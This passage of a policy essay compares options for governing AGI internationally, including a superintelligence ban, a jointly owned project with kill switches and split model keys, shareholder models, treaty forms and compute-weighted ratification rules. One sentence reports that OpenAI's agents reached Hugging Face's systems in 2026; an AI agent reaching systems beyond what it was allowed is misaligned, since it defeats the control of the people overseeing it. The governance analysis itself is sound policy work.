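He believes that states could enforce the ban because advanced AI depends on a supply chain dominated by a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and the American firm NVIDIA designs most of them. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Each member would enforce the ban at home, and members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider who tried to build the technology.

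A ban has the advantage of requiring agreement on only one thing, so the parties could sign it without settling who owns AGI or how a global public should vote. Miotti points out that no government has an interest in a machine that could overpower its security forces. He also notes how varied the supporters are. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both backed a prohibition in autumn 2025.

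Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than he suggests. He answers doubts about feasibility by pointing out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But several states have built them since then, and the world survived because nobody used them. He says superintelligence would act without human control once it existed, so a ban would have to prevent anyone from ever building it, which is a much stricter test. He also expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. A ban might therefore delay superintelligence, but the parties would need another arrangement before the ban stopped working.

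A ban on superintelligence would also leave AGI below that level unregulated. Such a ban could not simply go into the 2024 framework, because one of the framework's stated purposes for AGI is to bring about new forms of mind.

### Changing who owns the developer

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, sets out a plan for governments to build AGI together. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members would invest in one project, ban frontier training outside it and contract the work out to one or more companies. The paper defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, a much stricter definition than some people use.

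The main benefit of a single, jointly owned project would be time. With no close competitor, its managers could slow down or pause for a few months when the systems became dangerous, while a company in a race would risk falling behind if it did so. Joint ownership would also make it harder for one country to turn superintelligence into a world dictatorship. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive equity, cheap access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

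Forethought prefers this coalition to a United Nations project because it thinks the coalition would be more feasible and less prone to Security Council deadlock. It concedes that the coalition would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China. The note offers the scheme only tentatively, calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base", and raises concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

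The voting shares show why power is a worry. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders together 15 per cent, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be on sale to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as setting the AI's basic aims or releasing a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only equity that can vote were counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. It would then have two-thirds of the votes on its own, but would still need five other founders to agree.

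Technical safeguards would back up these votes. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so that unlocking it would require at least six founders. These safeguards might protect members better than a treaty clause, provided that the United States could not disable or bypass them in the half of the data centres on its soil.

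Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting private investors, pension funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States, buy their shares. The host government could still block an unsafe product or shut down development, but would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom argues that laws on property and company management already exist and have been tested over time, whereas an organisation invented for AGI might fail under pressure. Foreign elites who had invested in the company would also have less reason to sabotage it or race against it.

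Bostrom also claims that his model is fairer than it looks. Americans make up about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a nationalised American project would exclude the other 95.8 per cent. He compares his model with such a project using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans held equal stakes in a national project and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for current share ownership worldwide.

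The difference is small, and it concerns who owns shares, not who controls the company. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests share classes with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. If 1 per cent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1 per cent would carry 91 per cent of the votes. He says both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but founders who wanted to keep control would have good reason to resist.

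Bostrom prefers his model to an AGI version of Intelsat mainly because companies could adopt it at once and with little public money. He also notes that Intelsat did not prevent competition, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik. He concedes that a partnership of governments might seem a more dignified way to enter a new era than a foreign corporation, and that most of the tax revenue from an American company would go to the United States.

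Common rules are needed under either kind of ownership. If the company were based in the United States, other governments could vote their shares and regulate its products within their own borders, but only the US government could order it to stop training. A constitution could fill that gap, though it would have to drop some of the 2024 framework's language, because AGI owned by a company's shareholders is hard to reconcile with AGI as a global commons.

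### Leaving the work to several bodies

Governments have so far created several partial arrangements. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes three levels of activity in autumn 2026: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and new United Nations processes open to every country. The Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI on 23 September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned at the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

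That position makes a universal constitution unlikely in the near future, but it need not prevent cooperation on particular dangers. Several bodies can start without waiting for a general agreement, try different methods, and copy what succeeds. If one fails, the others can carry on. Biometric Update describes a division of labour already taking shape, in which the United Nations provides a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments pass and enforce laws, and independent evaluators check compliance.

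Nobody has settled how these bodies should share responsibilities, and one government's decision can affect people far beyond its borders. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No international body had a role in reviewing the evidence for the order.

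The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop an inclusive multilateral framework with "independent and credible oversight" in a speech in Barbados on 23 November. He did not ask for a constitution, and such a framework might coordinate existing bodies or become a convention with duties of its own.

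### What a central body would gain and lose

Other fields have decades of experience with the trade-offs between having one governing body and having many. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from trade, climate and arms control. It defines centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, for example, while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment.

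**Political power.** A central body can influence states and other organisations more than separate bodies can. Drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other, as when the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. This supports a single AGI charter in principle. But the WTO has its influence because members value access to each other's markets, and a state would lose nothing comparable by ignoring the two councils. Cihon and colleagues suspect that the power of institutions such as the WTO may largely reflect that of the United States, which backed them.

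A single organisation avoids duplicate secretariats and competing demands for scarce experts. It also costs less to attend, which matters most to poor countries and civil society groups. If ten AI bodies each met three times a year, a ministry with two AI specialists would have to cover 30 meetings. This argument holds well for a two-council constitution, as long as the councils replace existing forums rather than add to the number of meetings.

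A global constitution could take more than a decade to come into force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. On the same schedule, a charter begun in January 2027 would not take effect until 2038. More parties can also mean longer talks. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. Delay is a strong objection to the 2024 framework, because negotiators would have to agree on sentience, ownership and blockchain voting before inspectors could start work. It is a weaker objection to a short charter on a few urgent dangers.

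A central body can be brittle. It can outlive the problem it was designed for or fall under the influence of those it regulates. Critics accused the World Health Organization of being unduly influenced by companies during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. A visible failure could also discredit better proposals later. The 2024 framework's replaceable protocols partly address this brittleness, but its second council, the Ethics Council, adds little protection. It only advises, so a company that captured the Governance Council could ignore it. Separate bodies can also be captured, since powerful companies can afford to lobby all of them.

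Agreements tend to attract more members when they demand less. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change imposed few legal duties so that the American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. The 2024 framework is meant to attract global participation, but it would also have states accept emergency intervention, common ownership and possibly rights for machines. The dilemma is milder for AGI in one respect, because only a few countries host developers that could build it soon, whereas nearly every country adds to climate change. A strict agreement among those few might therefore control most of the danger, but they also have the most to lose from strict rules.

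States and companies can engage in forum shopping, moving a question to whichever body suits them. Developed countries moved intellectual property from a United Nations trade conference to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when arms talks stalled, and it produced the Ottawa Treaty. A constitution would limit forum shopping among its members, but not by governments that stayed outside. It could also create opportunities for forum shopping within the charter, because a company that received unfavourable advice from the Ethics Council could appeal to the Governance Council or campaign for an online vote among participants.

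A central body makes contradictory policies less likely, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. Many trade treaties eventually came together in the WTO, although that took decades. Computing power is a promising subject for a central AGI body because it affects almost every use of AI. Smitsman and colleagues' framework provides only for collaboration between its councils and existing organisations, so it would need a rule on which body prevails when they disagree.

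Cihon and colleagues think that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of tasks could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one may be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies conflict, cooperate and fill gaps on their own. By late 2026 these bodies had begun to cooperate, but none could inspect a laboratory abroad or stop a dangerous training run. That gap is a good reason to create a new institution for those tasks, but it does not justify a constitution that covers everything else.

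### How one expert panel rated the models

The Millennium Project asked a large group of people about models for global governance. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) defines AGI as AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems about as well as people or better. The research began with 22 questions to 55 experts from the United States, China, the European Union, Russia, the United Kingdom and Canada. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025) presents the experts' views, including those of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates.

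The staff then built a wider survey from the answers and ran it from 15 November to 31 December 2023. It used the Real-Time Delphi method, in which participants can return as often as they like to read others' comments and change their answers. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 gave at least one answer. They included diplomats, lawyers, futurists and philosophers as well as AI specialists. About 39 per cent came from Europe and only 3 per cent from Africa. Between 179 and 190 people rated each of five models for effectiveness.

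| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body that uses narrow AI systems to help supervise AGI | 51% | 19% |
| UN AGI agency that shares some tasks with other UN bodies and the WTO | 47% | 25% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% |
| UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 26% |

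The multi-stakeholder body would include governments, companies, academics and civil society, and narrow AI systems would carry out set tasks and report to them. Some participants called this the most realistic model. One liked the use of AI but thought choosing the members might be harder than building the technology. Another doubted that a narrow system could judge whether an AGI had broken an ethical principle. Both doubts apply to the 2024 framework, which also needs a way to choose representatives and relies on software to detect violations.

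The UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI drew many practical complaints. Participants expected the line between the two to move, and the divisions to quarrel over cases near it. One thought the distinction would not matter once AGI existed. Yet elsewhere in the survey, 49 per cent gave nine or ten out of ten to a clear distinction between AGI governance and the governance of narrower AI. People may want different rules for AGI but not a separate bureaucracy.

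Ownerless AGI would emerge from many developers working together. The example in the question was Goertzel's SingularityNET. Supporters valued open code and thought decentralised development would happen whatever governments did. One critic wrote that without ownership there would be no accountability. Another feared a class system among AGIs, in which many free and trustworthy systems would individually have no power while numerous corporate or government systems would have a great deal.

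These results cannot establish which model is best. Even a random sample of 180 people would give each percentage a margin of error of about seven points, and this sample was not random. Participants rated each model separately, so they could approve of several. They also did not rate a ban, a company with worldwide shareholders or a two-council constitution. The Millennium Project reports broad agreement that governance should be both global and national, which is more consistent with an international body that relies on national regulators than with one that would replace them.

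### Comparing the options

The arguments favour a smaller charter than the 2024 framework. It would cover the most dangerous systems, give one council inspectors and a clear procedure for stopping training, and leave the sharing of benefits and the status of artificial minds to later agreements. The drafter would lose some of the advantage of weighing everything together, but governments could start inspections while they argued about the rest, and a failed negotiation on machine rights would not undo the safety rules. Nobody has tried most of the options on AGI, so the ratings below rest on argument and analogy.

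| Option | Speed | Legitimacy | Enforceability | Risk of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad constitution | Slow: states must agree on safety, benefits and artificial minds together | Potentially high, if most states ratify it and the public has a real say | Weak unless the countries that host developers join and admit inspectors | High if the Governance Council gains strong powers, since the Ethics Council only advises |
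| Specialised agency | Medium: technical rules are easier to agree than ownership | Medium to high: all states can join, but experts make many decisions | Medium: IAEA-style inspectors can check sites, while an ICAO-style body depends on national regulators | Fairly low: it has a narrow task and owns no AI |
| Ban on superintelligence | Uncertain: there is only one main question, but the leading AI powers must agree on it | Disputed: it protects everyone from the risk but also denies everyone the possible benefits | Medium while chips and data centres are easy to trace, then weaker | Low while it holds, but very high if a secret project succeeds |
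| Joint AGI project | Medium: nine founders can agree faster than 190 states, but must fund and build the project | Low to medium: several governments share control, but most of the world has little say | Strong inside the project, weaker against countries that refuse to join | High: one project leads the world and one country holds 52 per cent |
| Companies with worldwide shareholders | Fast: company law already exists | Low to medium: foreigners can invest, but poor people have very little influence | Strong for the host government, weak for all others | High with a single company or special voting shares, lower with several competitors |
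| Several overlapping bodies | Fast to start, slow to close gaps | Mixed: some bodies admit every state, others only a few | Weak across borders, since none can stop a training run abroad | Low within each body, but rich states and companies can dominate many of them |

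## Choosing the legal form and bringing it into force

Even a short charter on the most dangerous systems would need a legal form, which the four authors of the 2024 framework left open. Governments could negotiate a framework convention, found an organisation by treaty, ask the United Nations General Assembly to set up a body, start with a pact among a few leading states, or send delegates to a constituent assembly. The choice affects who writes the text, whose consent it needs and whether it can reach AI companies. It also affects how long the work takes, and earlier cases vary a great deal:

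| Case | Work began | Text settled | In force | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 50 ratifications |
| Statute of the IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 18 ratifications, including three of five named states |
| Law of the Sea Convention | December 1973 | April 1982 | November 1994 | 60 ratifications |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | Ratification by all three negotiating states |
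| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | September 2024 | August 2025 | Launched September 2025 | A General Assembly resolution |
| European constitution | February 2002 | October 2004 | Never | Ratification by all 25 member states |

### Treaties open to every state

A framework convention is a treaty that states general duties and leaves the detailed rules to later protocols. For the climate convention, the General Assembly set up a negotiating committee, open to any member, where diplomats drafted the text. Each state then decided whether to ratify the convention, and later whether to ratify each protocol separately. If the Assembly opened AGI talks in December 2026 and the process took as long as it did for the climate convention, an AGI convention would enter into force in March 2030.

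The detailed limits could take much longer. The Kyoto Protocol's emission targets became binding in 2005, eleven years after the climate convention did. The ozone treaties were quicker, with a framework convention agreed in 1985, the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1987, and the protocol in force by January 1989. Few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and some were already working on substitutes. Few companies can build AGI either, but they have no substitute to sell, so limits on AGI could take longer to agree than the ozone limits did.

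The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets each party decide whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies. A party that doesn't must still address the risks from those companies' AI through other measures. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. An AGI convention with the same two clauses could attract many signatures but change little inside the leading laboratories.

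A founding treaty creates the organisation at once. A group of twelve governments prepared the IAEA's statute, a conference of 81 states approved it, and each state then ratified it. A provisional version of the organisation can start work earlier. [Re]Group Playbook dates the formal establishment of the International Civil Aviation Organization to April 1947, more than two years after the Chicago conference, but a provisional organisation had been running since 1945. An AGI inspectorate could likewise hire staff and test its methods while parliaments debated ratification.

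The Law of the Sea Convention comes closest to binding companies directly. A company that wants to explore the deep seabed needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which the convention created. An AGI agency could license training runs in the same way. The convention also calls the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, much as Smitsman and colleagues would make AGI a global commons. Industrialised countries refused to accept the original mining rules. The convention entered into force only after negotiators had rewritten them, almost 21 years after the conference that drafted it first met, and the United States has still not joined.

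### Routes without a universal treaty

The General Assembly can create a body by resolution, without ratification. Member states agreed on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2024 and settled its terms by resolution the following August, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The same resolution created a scientific panel on AI. The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). According to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted by allAfrica (2026), 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI.

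A resolution can give a body a mandate and a share of the UN budget, but it cannot oblige a state, let alone a company, to admit inspectors. A resolution also needs enough votes to pass. On 24 November 2026 an Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft supporting the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* adds that the draft left out military uses of AI and goes to the full Assembly in December.

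A simple majority was enough in the committee, but the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the members voting in the full Assembly for budgetary and other important questions. By that standard, the Russian draft would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against, 12 more than it received. Some governments may have been objecting to Russia and its co-sponsors, which included North Korea and Belarus, rather than to the content. Even so, a new agency with its own budget would probably need a broader coalition.

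A pact among a few leading states needs the fewest signatures. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1958, but they finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks of talks in Moscow in July 1963, partly by leaving out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. More than 100 other states later signed the treaty, which they had not written.

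For AGI, the essential parties would be the United States and China. They host most of the leading developers, and each would have to make its companies comply through its own law, so this route could have the greatest practical effect on companies. But it would give the other 191 UN members no say. American consent could also be hard to secure, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where 34 of the 100 senators can defeat it.

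Governments did not convene the constituent assembly that Guerreschi had proposed for 2025. His model, the American convention of 1787, met for less than four months. Its delegates were authorized only to revise the Articles of Confederation, which required the states' unanimous consent to amend. Instead, they wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it. The ninth state approved it in June 1788.

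The European constitution also began in a convention, made up of members of parliament and government representatives, but every member state had to ratify the result. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, and it never took effect. Both assemblies produced a text, so much of the difference in outcome came from the ratification rule. Under Guerreschi's condition that the United States and China take part together or not at all, either country could have kept both out by refusing. An assembly could give the public and smaller countries more influence over the draft, but governments would still have to consent before the text bound their companies.

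### The Glenn panel's convention and agency

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, asked Jerome Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. Glenn lists eight members, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who funds AI safety research. They served in their personal capacities, so their report carries expert authority but does not commit any government.

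The panel's 2025 report combines several of the routes above. It asks the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, at which states would consider four measures:

- A global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warnings.
- An international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI.
- A UN framework convention with flexible protocols. It would sort AGI risks into tiers, with stronger measures for higher tiers, from standards and licensing up to "red lines" that developers may not cross.
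- A study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, possibly along the lines of the IAEA.

A resolution could create an observatory to start collecting evidence while states negotiated the convention. The convention could then set general duties, and protocols could change with the technology. This sequence would avoid much of the delay that is likely under the 2024 framework.

However, the sequence puts the least urgent powers first. An observatory can warn of a dangerous training run, but cannot inspect or stop it. The agency that might do so would have to wait for a feasibility study and then a treaty. A drafter who accepted the panel's plan could shorten the wait by writing basic inspection duties into the convention, but this would make the negotiation harder.

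### Entry-into-force rules

An entry-into-force clause can require a certain number of ratifications or name the states that must ratify. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed ratification by any 60 states. Governments adopted it in July 1998, and it took effect in July 2002 without the United States, Russia, China or India.

The International Criminal Court can prosecute people even though several great powers have not joined it. It can try citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory. An AGI charter could use the same principle to cover harm that a system trained elsewhere causes in a member state. But the court tries only individuals, not companies, and depends on states to make arrests. The United States has sanctioned court officials over some of their investigations.

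The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 uses the opposite rule. It lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations, and all of them must ratify before it can take effect. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature because it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

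Negotiators named the states that had to ratify the test-ban treaty because several nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan or Israel remained free to test. If the treaty had needed only 60 ratifications, it would have been in force for more than two decades, but it would not have bound the United States or China. A named list protects each party from being bound while other listed states are not, but it also gives every state on the list a veto.

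Mixed rules lie between these extremes. The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so none of the five could block it alone. The Montreal Protocol needed 11, from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how a weighted ratification rule can give a veto to an unexpected state. The protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36.1 per cent, decided not to ratify. The others had produced 63.9 per cent, but without Russia's 17.4 per cent they fell short at 46.5 per cent. Russia could therefore bargain over its ratification, and the protocol took effect only after Russia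 ratified in late 2004.

### A worked example with computing power

An AGI charter could weight ratifications by computing capacity, since the states that host the most AI chips could do most to enforce it. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about 10 per cent. The figures date from early 2025, and the dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so they are only a rough guide to frontier capacity in late 2026.

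Under a weighted rule, a state has a veto if all the other states together hold less than the required share. If the United States holds 75 per cent and China 15 per cent, the United States has a veto whenever the rule requires ratifying states to hold more than 25 per cent. China has one only when the requirement exceeds 85 per cent.

| Required share of computing capacity | Possible without the United States? | Possible without China? | Possible without both? |
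|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Yes | Yes | Only if every other holder ratifies |
| More than 25 per cent | No | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds | No | Yes | No |
| More than 85 per cent | No | No | No |

Setting the requirement at 10 per cent would remove the formal American veto, but three-quarters of the capacity would remain outside the charter if the United States stayed out. That veto mostly reflects power the United States already has because the machines are on its territory. China would probably object to the two-thirds rule because the United States and its allies could write the standards and start the institutions without China, even though it would not be bound unless it ratified the charter.

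A requirement above 85 per cent would assure each country that it would not have to slow down while the other raced ahead. It would also let either country keep the charter from taking effect indefinitely, as happened with the test-ban treaty. A drafter could reduce this problem by setting two thresholds. The council, incident reporting and shared testing could begin once any 30 states, say, had ratified, while limits on training would wait until states with more than 85 per cent of capacity had joined. Thirty willing states could then have a working institution within a few years, though it would lack authority over most frontier training.

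The charter would also need a measurement date and a counting rule. The Montreal Protocol used consumption in 1986 and Kyoto used emissions in 1990, so no state could change its weight by building or closing factories during the talks. For AI chips, drafters would have to decide whether those in an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates count towards the UAE's total or the United States'. Counting by location is more useful for inspections because the host controls access to the building, though counting by ownership may better reflect who can order the company to stop.

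### Where governments stood in late 2026

By September 2026, AI had become a central subject of diplomacy. In that month's UN General Assembly general debate, 128 of 194 delegations raised it, compared with five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change.

On 21 September, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. More than 30 countries have since backed it. The signatories ask companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN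 members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The appeal uses the cautious word "explore" and is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the appeal creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. France has a parallel effort. President Emmanuel Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security.

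Singapore, which had signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, went further within days. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reports that Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan asked states to consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he suggested starting with comparable testing methods and quick cross-border reports of serious incidents, which governments could agree on while they still disagreed about how to govern AI. His convention resembles the Glenn panel's in form, but it would not depend on a definition of AGI because it would cover AI safeguards in general.

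Other governments made rival proposals at the same session. [Re]Group Playbook records that Türkiye asked for a UN convention, Britain for global principles, Germany for mandatory testing and incident reports, and Austria for an instrument on autonomous weapons. Many of these ideas are compatible, since a framework convention could contain principles and lead to a protocol on testing. Still, the proposals show that governments had not agreed on what kind of document to negotiate.

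At the Barbados summit on AI safety in November, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* notes that the summit did not aim to adopt a treaty or binding rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline falls after his departure. He said he would urge his successor to give AI particular attention.

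Poorer countries have asked for more than safety rules. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit's closing document urged governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, which includes commitments on AI. She told Goldberg that some developing countries suspected at the time that talk of AI safety was a way to block their access to the technology. She sees more agreement on safety now, but a charter that requires inspections without helping countries gain access to AI could revive that suspicion.

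The American government opposes global governance of AI but accepts some cooperation. In September 2025 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. He repeated this position in milder terms a year later. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, Washington prefers to export American AI so widely that American standards become the world's. Its separate agreement with China on AI incidents suggests that Washington will accept narrow arrangements that leave American companies under American law.

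China favours a stronger role for the United Nations and also wants to lead an organisation of its own. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. TRT World reports that a Chinese white paper of June 2026 repeated the plan and called for a global governance framework under the UN. In *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, Zhao (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that preparations were speeding up. But China could support a UN framework and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. It did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian appeal at launch.

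The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Neither meeting has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants the Assembly to adopt a resolution starting negotiations. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed the network's declaration by 23 November. The wording of any such resolution would be the first reliable sign that governments had moved from discussing a treaty to drafting one.

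### Waiting for a crisis or starting without the great powers

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The Chernobyl nuclear accident is good evidence for this. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet authorities did not tell neighbouring countries. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention that obliges states to report such accidents quickly, and it was in force a month later. The negotiators could build on guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985.

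But a crisis does not guarantee an agreement. The atomic bomb alarmed governments in 1945, and the Baruch Plan still failed. COVID-19 killed millions, yet states adopted the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. Even then, they postponed a difficult annex on sharing dangerous pathogens. Chernobyl led to a narrow duty that every government could accept. An AGI constitution would require far more of governments, so a comparable accident might lead to little more than an incident-reporting treaty.

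The AI incidents of 2026 have fit this pattern so far. Two months after OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems, the Finnish-Norwegian appeal cited this kind of behaviour as a reason to act. The governments responded with a declaration. A more serious accident might lead them to go further, but it might also be the disaster the charter was supposed to prevent. A text written in a panic could also give emergency powers to whoever was best placed to use them.

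Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that middle powers can begin without the United States and China. According to PYMNTS's summary of their case, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could require testing before release and independent audits as a condition of access to their combined markets. Macron would apply a similar condition to companies that rejected the Paris Call. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wants purchase contracts to let a government cut off a model in an emergency. Even a small country could demand this, though a large buyer could more easily insist on it.

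This approach can influence companies without the consent of their home governments. A developer that earned $20 billion a year in the coalition's markets would probably accept audits that cost it $1 billion. But if the coalition demanded a six-month pause in training, the developer might give up the $20 billion rather than lose its lead over a rival. Conditions on market access therefore work well for requiring testing and transparency, but less well for stopping AGI development. The United States might also treat the conditions as a trade barrier and retaliate.

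The coalition is not yet united. Of the countries that LaForge and Orr name, South Africa and several EU members signed the September appeal at launch, but India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil did not. The UN discussions on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, also suggest that support from middle powers may not be enough to secure a treaty. Many of them wanted one throughout the discussions, but in November 2026 states put off the question of regulating these weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru.

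Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that treaty talks take years while companies carry on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws on AI and computer hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. This would be faster than any of the five routes and would bind companies directly. But it depends on these two powers, which host the developers or buy from them, and other countries would still have no right to inspect anything.

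The case for starting now is stronger than the case for waiting, because the middle powers' first steps would also prepare for a crisis. They could agree on a short treaty that needs few ratifications to take effect, use it to report incidents and share testing, and leave it open to the United States and China. If an accident then changed minds in Washington or Beijing, diplomats would have a tested text and a working secretariat, as they had after Chernobyl. Until at least one of those two governments joined, members could refuse to buy a dangerous system but would have no legal power to stop its training.

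## Defining what is regulated and checking compliance

Even if the United States and China both joined a charter, its inspectors would need to know which training they could stop. They could not work this out from a rule that "nobody may build AGI without a licence", because a company learns what a system can do only by building and testing it. The company could break the rule without any way of knowing beforehand that it applied. By the time tests revealed AGI, the system would also already exist, and someone could steal it or lose control of it. The duty to get a licence therefore has to depend on a test that people can apply before training starts.

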